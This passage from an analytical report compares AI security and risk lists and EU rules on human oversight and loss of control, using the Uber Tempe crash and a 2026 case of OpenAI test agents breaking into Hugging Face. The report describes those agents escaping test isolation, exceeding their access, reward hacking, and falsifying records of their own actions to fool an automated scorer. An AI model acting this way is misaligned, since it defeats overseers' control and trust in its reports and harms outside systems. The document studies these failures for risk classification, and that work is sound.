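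| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Yes | One program's sales push prices down, which makes other programs sell |
| ASI09 Trust Exploitation | Partly | Grid operators may trust the controller too much, but it can't talk them into anything |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Yes, for reward hacking | A controller that earns rewards for avoiding overloads cuts off a whole district |

Agent Goal Hijack and Unexpected Code Execution depend most on text, because the attacker usually has to give the agent new instructions or get it to produce a program. ASI09 also depends partly on language, since Resilient Cyber reports that OWASP attributes people's trust in agents to the agents' fluency, apparent emotional intelligence and perceived expertise. An engineer monitoring a grid controller may trust it for another reason, such as ten years without a fault.

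Tool Misuse and Cascading Failures can occur without an attacker or a language model. Both concern what a system does with its authority, and a robot or a trading program can have a lot of authority. But engineers building a grid controller have little reason to consult a list for language-model agents. They would more likely consult OWASP's machine learning list, which has no entry for either risk.

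## How European Union rules list oversight and loss of control

The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, can apply to a power grid controller built with machine learning or a hospital's diagnostic model as well as to a chatbot. For systems classed as high-risk, one article lists attacks on models and another requires human oversight. A code of practice under the same law covers the most advanced general-purpose models and lists loss of control as a risk that providers must always assess. The code also sets conditions for when a risk is serious enough to list, whereas OWASP has published no such conditions for its machine learning list.

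### Attacks and accidents in Article 15

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it belongs to a product that EU safety law already regulates. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. Annex I covers the products, which include medical devices. The bank's fraud classifier is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud. A lender's credit model is high-risk, so it is a better example here.

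Paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 15* names five things that security measures must address where appropriate.

| Named item | Description in the article | At a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate the training data | Borrowers send false feedback about past loans |
| Model poisoning | Attacks that try to manipulate pre-trained components used in training | A supplier's component secretly favours certain applicants |
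| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | An applicant adjusts the figures on a form until the model approves the loan |
| Confidentiality attacks | None | Somebody works out whose records were in the training data |
| Model flaws | None | The model gives absurdly high scores to people with two employers, and a broker finds out |

The Act uses "model poisoning" in a narrower sense than NIST, whose term also covers changes to a finished model's parameters. The Act's sense is closer to OWASP's transfer learning attack. The Act also lists "confidentiality attacks", a term broad enough to cover membership inference, model inversion and model extraction.

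"Model flaws" is the only item that doesn't describe an attack. But paragraph 5 begins by requiring resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, so a flaw probably counts only if an outsider could use it. The item also overlaps with the others, since a model that is easy to evade has a flaw.

Paragraph 4 covers accidents. It requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise in their surroundings, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans. For systems that keep learning after release, it also requires providers to reduce feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, as could happen in the bank's monthly retraining.

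*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that adversarial and non-adversarial causes can both change a model's outputs, through the model itself, its inputs or its training data. The Act covers non-adversarial causes in paragraph 4 and adversarial ones in paragraph 5. If fraud detection were high-risk, the bank would have to prepare for both the mass freeze and an extortionist's imitation of it.

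### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. Oversight is therefore partly a safeguard against risks that Article 15 fails to prevent, whether or not an attacker causes them.

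The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. A provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
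- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list, has a stricter rule. The deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

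Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that its legislative history doesn't explain why. They also argue that the causes of the bias don't match the Act's division of responsibility between providers and deployers. For example, a provider can design a clear screen and put a warning in the manual, but the deployer decides how many cases each person must review.

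Awareness wouldn't have helped the bank's overloaded reviewer much, and none of the five abilities concerns time or workload. A regulator could argue that nobody with too many cases can "effectively" oversee a system, and Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary support. But neither article mentions overload, so a deployer could easily miss it. A stop button would have helped only if somebody had been watching when the freezes began.

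Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic institute in Germany, makes a more general objection in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. He thinks too many people treat human oversight as a panacea, even though reviewers don't always judge a model's decisions well, partly because they often can't tell how the model reached its result. A lender could therefore give its reviewers every power in Article 14 and still catch few of the model's mistakes.

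Making oversight a duty has an advantage over listing it under particular attacks, as ATLAS and the OWASP AI Exchange do, because a provider has to plan for it whatever risks it expects. But a duty to provide a control doesn't specify how the control can fail, and automation bias is the only such failure that Article 14 names. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, has a similar gap. Its recitals give bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency as examples of risks inherent in AI, but not poor oversight.

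### When these duties apply

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14 and 15 and most other requirements for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
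| Products in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Many older systems will stay exempt for longer. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. Under the Omnibus, the first unit's sale date counts for every unit of the same type and model, so a manufacturer can keep selling an unchanged design. It is less clear whether a lender that retrains its model every month has changed the design.

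The Omnibus also narrows which learned controllers count as high-risk. A system now counts as a safety component only if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A heating controller that only saves energy would usually not qualify, though *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, notes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. Requirements for AI in machinery, such as warehouse robots, will come through separate machinery rules.

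### The Code of Practice's conditions for a systemic risk

The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives providers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the chapter would affect only about 5 to 15 providers.

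A provider first compiles a list of risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, it takes account of serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials more likely or more harmful;
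- loss of control: people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
- cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale;
- harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code's definition of loss of control doesn't require an attacker. The Code lists misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals among the possible causes. The definition concerns whether people are able to control the model, so it wouldn't cover the mass freeze even if the bank's classifier were a frontier model. The bank could have switched off the automatic freezes at any time, but nobody did. Oversight can fail, then, without loss of control in the Code's sense.

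The Code treats the level of human oversight as a possible source of systemic risk, one of 13 "affordances" and other circumstances it lists. It also lists the ability to evade oversight as one of 14 relevant capabilities. A provider therefore considers weak oversight when it analyses a risk, but weak oversight isn't itself one of the specified risks.

The Code's security commitments go further than most security lists by treating the model as a possible attacker. They define insider threats to include accidental leaks and hostile operations by AI models, such as a model copying its own parameters out of secure storage. A provider that plans its security for such a model is also preparing for one form of loss of control. Attacks and accidents are hard to separate here because the model could cause harm that no person intended, yet the defences are much the same as those against a dishonest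 employee.

### Loss of control, condition by condition

The Code lists three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, taken from the Act's definition, and six contributing characteristics. It doesn't publish an assessment of any specified risk against them. The last column of the table applies each characteristic to loss of control.

| Characteristic | Type | Does loss of control have it? |
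|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models | Essential | Mostly. Self-replication and strategic deception require advanced capabilities, but people can also lose control of a crude program |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Depends on the case. A model that resists shutdown in a sealed laboratory affects almost nobody, while one that runs inside thousands of companies could do great damage |
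| Impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | Yes. Businesses that build products on a model also take on its tendency to resist control |
| Grows with capabilities or emerges at the frontier | Contributing | Yes. A more capable model has more ways to avoid correction |
| Grows with reach | Contributing | Partly. More users mean more opportunities for failure, but one copy with access to a power grid might be enough |
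| High velocity | Contributing | Often. Software can copy itself in minutes, though people could also lose control gradually over years |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | Yes. A model outside human control could carry out cyberattacks, another specified risk |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Usually. People who can't modify or shut down a model have lost the normal means of repair |
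| Asymmetric impact: a few actors or events cause disproportionate harm | Contributing | Yes. One company's training run could affect millions of people |

Loss of control fits the contributing characteristics well. The first essential characteristic is the hardest to apply, because the definition of loss of control is broader than its examples. If a factory's control program has no working off switch, people can't reliably shut it down, but because of poor engineering rather than an advanced capability. The first essential characteristic excludes such cases only if providers read the definition together with the examples.

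Besides the conditions, the Code says it took international approaches into account, as recital 110 of the Act suggests. That recital already mentions unintended problems of control and models that copy themselves. Loss of control could have made the list partly because other governments and experts were already worried about it.

None of the conditions requires a past incident. The Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data don't yet permit a full assessment, and says providers should consider where current trends in research and adoption might lead. This approach is reasonable for a harm that could be irreversible, since waiting for a record of disasters would mean acting too late to prevent them, though it would be a poor basis for ranking common failures.

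### What the conditions exclude

Suppose a hospital uses a small model to look for tumours on chest X-rays. A radiologist is supposed to check every result but approves nearly all of them unread, and in one year the hospital misses 40 tumours. The harm to those patients may be irreversible, but it isn't a systemic risk under the Code, because the model isn't general-purpose and is far less capable than the most advanced models. If the hospital built the model for its own use, the harm also can't spread across a value chain.

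Even if 400 hospitals used the same model with equally poor oversight and more people were harmed, the risk would still not meet the first essential condition, and the contributing characteristics can't make up for that.

The hospital's case belongs under Articles 14 and 15 instead, assuming the model needs an outside body's approval as a medical device. But those articles won't apply to such products until August 2028, and a model already in use may be exempt for longer if its design doesn't change. Until then, the hospital has to rely on medical device law and its own procedures.

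The exclusion suits a code addressed to a handful of companies, but not a security list for machine learning generally, where it would remove almost every risk to fraud detectors, credit models and learned controllers. The essential conditions mostly determine which companies have to act, while several of the contributing conditions, such as speed and irreversibility, describe the harm itself and apply equally to small models.

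### A list of examples compared with a list with conditions

Article 15(5) lists attacks for a lender to consider, but gives no reason for choosing them and no criteria for adding others. It doesn't name attacks that slow a model down with demanding inputs, but these are probably covered because the paragraph begins with a general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance". The named attacks show what this duty means in practice, and its general wording covers attacks that nobody had thought of in 2024. A top ten list has no such general duty, so leaving an attack out of it matters more.

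The Code's method makes it easier to argue about a particular entry. Someone who thinks loss of control shouldn't be on the list can say which condition it fails, and a provider can add a new risk without waiting for an amendment. But phrases such as "significant impact" require a lot of judgement, and the provider making that judgement also bears the consequences. The four specified risks limit this problem because a provider can't choose not to assess them.

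For each of the four specified risks, the provider must define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, including one that the model hasn't reached. For other systemic risks, it can use different criteria if tiers aren't suitable. The provider can proceed with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. A tier for loss of control might be a model's ability to copy itself to an outside server without help, which the provider can test before release. It would be harder to measure whether the model is likely to try.

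### Objections and changes since 2025

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, objecting that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, the chairs describe difficult trade-offs and legal constraints but call the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They shared one concern about scope, warning that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to limit the obligations to risks specific to the most advanced models.

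In March 2025, civil society groups and several members of the European Parliament objected to a draft that made it optional to assess many risks to fundamental rights. The final text requires providers to consider such risks when they compile their lists, and gives discrimination and privacy as examples. This answers only part of the objection, because a provider can still conclude that discrimination isn't systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities, which is hard to show for a harm like discrimination that much weaker models already cause.

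The chairs also asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. On that schedule, the first review would come in mid-2027. The Omnibus left the four specified risks unchanged but removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through an implementing act (a binding decision on how to apply a law), on the grounds that codes have limited legal effect. Providers can rely on a code that has been assessed as adequate, but following it doesn't create a presumption that they comply with the law.

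The Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The same year, the Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office powers to inspect and fine companies over certain AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. National authorities will generally supervise a lender's credit model or a hospital's diagnostic model.

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, introduced a reporting duty in September 2026. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) explains that manufacturers now have 24 hours to report a product vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting. The law covers products, not how an organisation deploys an agent. If a company gave an agent too many permissions and it deleted customer records by mistake, that would not by itself trigger the duty,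 because no attacker had exploited a vulnerability.

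## Two incidents without a human attacker and where each list puts them

In March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody intended either event. The car did what its designers had specified while its operator wasn't watching the road, and the agents did things that OpenAI had neither asked for nor permitted. Both cases are well documented, so they can test the lists in ways that a hypothetical example about a bank can't.

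### The collision in Tempe

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, which included no language model. It drove itself along routes that Uber had mapped in advance, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, it was travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit, when a woman began to push a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk.

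According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software then reclassified her repeatedly.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
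| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane beside the car |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
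| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally expected a vehicle or bicycle to travel along its lane. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, none of which it expected to cross. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

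At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. Uber had designed the software to suppress braking for one second in such an emergency, because the company worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The software did not alert the operator when the second began.

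The suppression ended 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the permitted braking to prevent the collision. Uber had not designed the software to brake hard only to make a collision less severe, so the software sounded an alert and started to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the collision with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an obvious interest in that result, and its model assumed ideal sensors. But a British research centre also staged the collision on a closed course with a dummy, and the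 standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

### Why the operator didn't intervene

Uber's design made the operator the main safeguard in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up with one second left. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the collision or made it less severe. It concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the driving software.

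The NTSB also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system poorly because it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car, partly to run more cars. It had cameras pointing at the operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using their phones. Uber had no safety division, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

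Uber had trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks. In interviews, operators said they routinely encountered such pedestrians, yet Uber's software had no way to account for this possibility from the start.

The operator's situation was nearly the opposite of the bank reviewer's, who had 4,000 frozen accounts to check. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and she probably had little to do on most of those trips. Research that the NTSB cites suggests that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer, so improving the software could have made her less attentive. A limit on workload would have helped the bank's reviewer but not the operator in Tempe. Oversight failures, in which the people or mechanisms meant to stop a harmful action don't do so, can therefore require quite different controls depending on their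 cause.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second suppression. The first two changes improve human oversight, while the other two make the car less dependent on it.

In a more recent collision, a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, who reported minor injuries. The US road safety regulator opened an evaluation on 28 January 2026. The NTSB was still investigating in September, so nobody has established the cause. Waymo classes the car's system as Level 4, which means it doesn't rely on a driver to take over within its operating area. If the car made a mistake, a distracted driver may not be part of the explanation.

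### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The second incident began with a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full abilities. The agents used two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The internal model did most of the damage. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

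| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents start leaving one another messages in a shared service that supplies software packages, and some reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff trace a security alert to the test, and the on-call responders advise that it doesn't need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails, and OpenAI discovers the takeover and shuts the service down |
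| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

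The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes, using login details that its users had accidentally exposed and flaws in the company's software. They also copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On his own website, Dubach adds up the company's daily totals and gets 17,613 actions.

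OpenAI also invited outside investigators: Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep all these agents separate.

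### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI describes the intrusion as reward hacking, because the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions to the test online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

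The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test required. But they believed the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained improperly, so they looked for clues about how to fool it. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. If that is right, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief and could have passed the test without doing so.

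Wijk and colleagues have detailed evidence for this account, including about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. However, they spent only six days at OpenAI and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI also agreed the scope with them in advance and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues report no important redactions beyond those they point out.

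The disagreement about motive hardly affects the category, because looking for answers and trying to fool the scorer are both ways to earn a score without doing the task. It does affect the choice of controls, because storing the answers more securely would not have stopped agents that were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

Fortune (2026) suggested in July that the models may not have considered their work cheating. It quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts support Carreira's view that the agents didn't want to do damage, but they contradict the idea that the agents saw nothing wrong with what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway because they wanted to help the group. Of the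 533 agents active on the message board when the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part.

### Where each list puts the two incidents

The placements in this table are inferences from each list's definitions, not classifications by the projects that publish the lists.

| List | Tempe collision | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP machine learning top ten | None. Every entry describes an attacker's actions | None. The agents attacked servers and accounts, not a model |
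| OWASP AI Exchange | No threat. Human oversight is a control, and it failed | No threat for OpenAI. Limits on what a model can do are controls, and they failed |
| OWASP language-model top ten, 2026 | None. The car had no language model | Excessive Agency. The agents had more access than their tasks needed |
| OWASP agent top ten | None. It covers only agents with language models | Rogue Agents, judging by behaviour. Nobody had compromised the agents |
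| MITRE ATLAS | None. A technique needs an adversary's goal | Several techniques, such as those for stealing passwords, if an agent can be an adversary |
| MITRE CWE | Possibly a new entry, for suppressing an emergency response without warning anyone | Existing entries for ordinary flaws, such as poor access control |
| NIST attack taxonomy | None. There was no attacker | None. Breaking into a server belongs in conventional taxonomies |
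| "Control incident", defined by NIST, NSA and CISA | No. The car stayed within its limits | Yes. Nobody told the agents to leave the test environment |
| Microsoft failure modes, 2019 | Incomplete testing. The software wasn't ready for people crossing away from crosswalks | Reward hacking. The agents pursued a score instead of the task |
| BIML risk analysis | Overconfidence. The operator stopped checking a system that usually worked | None in the top ten, which concern data, models and their outputs |
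| Microsoft agent taxonomy | None. It concerns agents built on generative models | Excessive agency. The agents went beyond what people expected of them |
| EU AI Act | Article 14, by analogy. It names automation bias | Probably none. An internal research model is not a high-risk system |
| EU Code of Practice | None. The software was not a general-purpose model | Loss of control, in part. OpenAI couldn't reliably direct the agents but could still shut them down |

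The intrusion plausibly fits eight of the 13 rows. The fatal collision fits only four, and two of those are doubtful. Four lists exclude the collision because the car had no language model or other generative or general-purpose model, although the type of model had little to do with why the operator was looking at her phone.

Even the lists that include the collision cover only part of it. Microsoft's entry on incomplete testing describes only the software's failure, and BIML's entry on overconfidence describes only the operator's. An analyst who had to choose one category would leave out either the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian or the company's failure to stop the operator, its main safeguard, from watching television.

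The "control incident" is the closest fit for the intrusion, because the agents certainly broke OpenAI's limits. It is less clear that they undermined human oversight. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents falsified parts of the record of their own actions, but their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, labels the intrusion an AI incident because it harmed property and an organisation's assets (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, OECD, 2026). The monitor's page is partly machine-written and doesn't represent the OECD's official view. The label doesn't help choose between the categories in the table, because it would fit an accident as well as an attack.

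The two incidents share a weakness that none of these categories names. Each company had switched off a safeguard for a test and relied on another that turned out to be too weak. Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking and relied on the operator. OpenAI ran its models without the safeguards in its customers' versions and relied on the isolation of the test environment. In OpenAI's later experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. OpenAI calls some of these results preliminary, and nobody has independently confirmed them. Still, a builder could look for this weakness before a test by listing every disabled safeguard and what is meant to replace it.

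### Autonomous threat actor or failure of governance

People disagree about whether the Hugging Face intrusion shows that a new kind of attacker exists or that OpenAI failed to contain and supervise its own test. Before anyone knew where the agents came from, Hugging Face compared the case to the "agentic attacker" that security researchers had been discussing, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) stresses that no human directed the attack and calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

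OpenAI partly agrees. It argues that organisations should stop assuming sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction, and it expects criminals to use groups of agents deliberately. Defenders have good reason to plan for such attacks, since an agent that breaks into a server does the same damage whether a criminal sent it or it escaped from a test.

The opposing view is that the failures were familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new, and that the lasting lessons are old ones, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and limiting what each set of credentials can do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

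OpenAI's own dates are the best evidence for this view. One of its teams noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. In June, responders found agents using the package service to communicate and reach other parts of the network, but let the test continue. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the service, and restarted its cybersecurity tests two days later. It had fixed some flaws by then, but the leaders responsible for incident response hadn't grasped how important the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

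These responders saw evidence of a problem and misjudged it. They were not distracted like Uber's operator or, as far as OpenAI's account shows, overloaded like the bank's reviewer. A rule to stop the test after any unauthorised communication between agents probably would have helped them, but an approval step or an attention monitor might not have.

One objection to calling the agents a threat actor is that they meant no harm, but malice is a poor test, since most thieves who steal passwords want something other than the victim's distress. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, but that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said after OpenAI's disclosure that he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. His remark describes the company's intentions, not the agents' conduct.

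Calling the intrusion a failure of isolation is also incomplete, because it explains how the agents got out but not why they kept trying. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the internal model had increasingly rewarded it for probing parts of its environment that were out of bounds. So the agents may have behaved like a threat actor partly because of how OpenAI trained them. If so, the two descriptions are compatible, and the dispute is mostly about who should act. Treating the agents as a new kind of attacker makes every company responsible for improving its defences, while treating the intrusion as a governance failure makes AI developers responsible for changing how they train and test models.

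OpenAI has some reason to prefer the first description, although its report also describes changes to its own containment, monitoring and training. There is little independent evidence on the second, because Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI not to examine its safeguards or its response. Most of what is known about OpenAI's mistakes therefore comes from OpenAI itself. Its admissions are fairly credible because they count against it, but they may be incomplete.

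### Whose system the list protects

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and to credentials for the company's services. The speed and scale of the intrusion were unusual, but the company would have had to respond to a human intruder in much the same way, by cutting off access, replacing the stolen credentials and repairing the flaws. The useful categories for Hugging Face are ATLAS's techniques and CWE's weaknesses. An entry on reward hacking wouldn't help the company much, since it can't change how OpenAI trains models.

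OpenAI had a different problem, which was that its agents acted in ways it describes as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Reward hacking, excessive agency and the control incident all point to things OpenAI could change, such as what it rewards during training, what access it gives agents and when it stops a test. A list of attack techniques would have described each step the agents took but not explained why a routine test became an intrusion.

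OpenAI was also a victim, because the agents took over its package service and later broke into other parts of its research systems. On 19 July, an alert triggered by that activity, not by anything at Hugging Face, led OpenAI to discover what had happened. OpenAI therefore needed both kinds of category for the same agents in the same month.

A list that sorts incidents by whether a human attacker was involved would handle this incident badly. An analyst would probably have filed the intrusion as an attack on 16 July, and would have had to move it to a category for accidents five days later, even though the damage to Hugging Face and the repairs it needed were the same. Recording the incident once for each affected system would avoid this. The list would record an intrusion for Hugging Face and a failure of control for OpenAI, and would link the two records so that nobody counted them as separate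 events.

The bank had permitted its mass freeze and Uber its delayed braking, but the intrusion was unauthorised. OpenAI neither permitted nor intended it, and Hugging Face hadn't agreed to it.

The woman in Tempe owned none of the systems involved. Nobody had tampered with the car or stolen its data, and it was still running when it hit her. A list that covers only harm to a system and its owner captures little of her death. To include it, a list must also cover harm the system can do to other people.

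## Criteria for listing a risk, applied to autonomy and oversight failures

Security projects disagree about which risks to list and whether a listed risk must involve an attacker. Few publish criteria that an outsider could apply to a new candidate, so the criteria have to come mainly from cases where existing categories worked badly.

### How the projects compare

Two more projects try to cover attacks and accidents together. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) presents the technology company Cisco's taxonomy of 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus 25 kinds of harmful content. A chatbot can produce some of that content, such as made-up facts, without being attacked. The report defines an objective as an attacker's goal, but one of its 19 objectives is "Harmful / Misleading / Inaccurate Content", which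 includes hallucinations.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, divides 53 threats among nine domains to help companies estimate their financial losses. Threats in some domains, such as Biases and Drift, don't require an attacker. The bank's mass freeze would come under Drift, which includes changes in users' behaviour. Huwyler includes a threat if it appears in a distinct way in operation and has documented evidence, yet model extraction appears in two domains. None of the nine domains covers human oversight, although Huwyler's introduction mentions oversight failures as a danger to security.

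*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026), an unofficial analysis by two of the list's leaders, reports that about 29 people scored the 20 candidate risks for OWASP's 2026 language-model list. Hundreds reportedly voted on earlier editions. Prompt injection came first in the vote but twelfth by incidents. It stayed in first place because the project combined scores. Combining only ranks would have put sensitive information disclosure first. The use of language models as weapons came eighth by incidents but seventeenth in the vote, and it didn't make the list.

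In the table, "no threshold" means that the publisher hasn't stated how much evidence an entry needs.

| Project | What it lists | Attacker required? | Evidence required | Who decides | Treatment of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP machine learning top ten | Attacks | Yes | No threshold | A small group of volunteers | None stated |
| OWASP language-model top ten, 2026 | Entry points, amplifiers and impacts | No | Survey scores (75%) and incident data (25%) | Survey respondents and project leaders | Folds narrow risks into broader ones |
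| OWASP agent top ten | Attacks, weaknesses and outcomes | Not for every entry | No threshold | Over 100 contributors and a review board | Accepts it; prompt injection maps to six entries |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attack techniques | Yes | At least a working demonstration, with the level shown | MITRE, with outside contributors | Sub-techniques; one act can count under several techniques |
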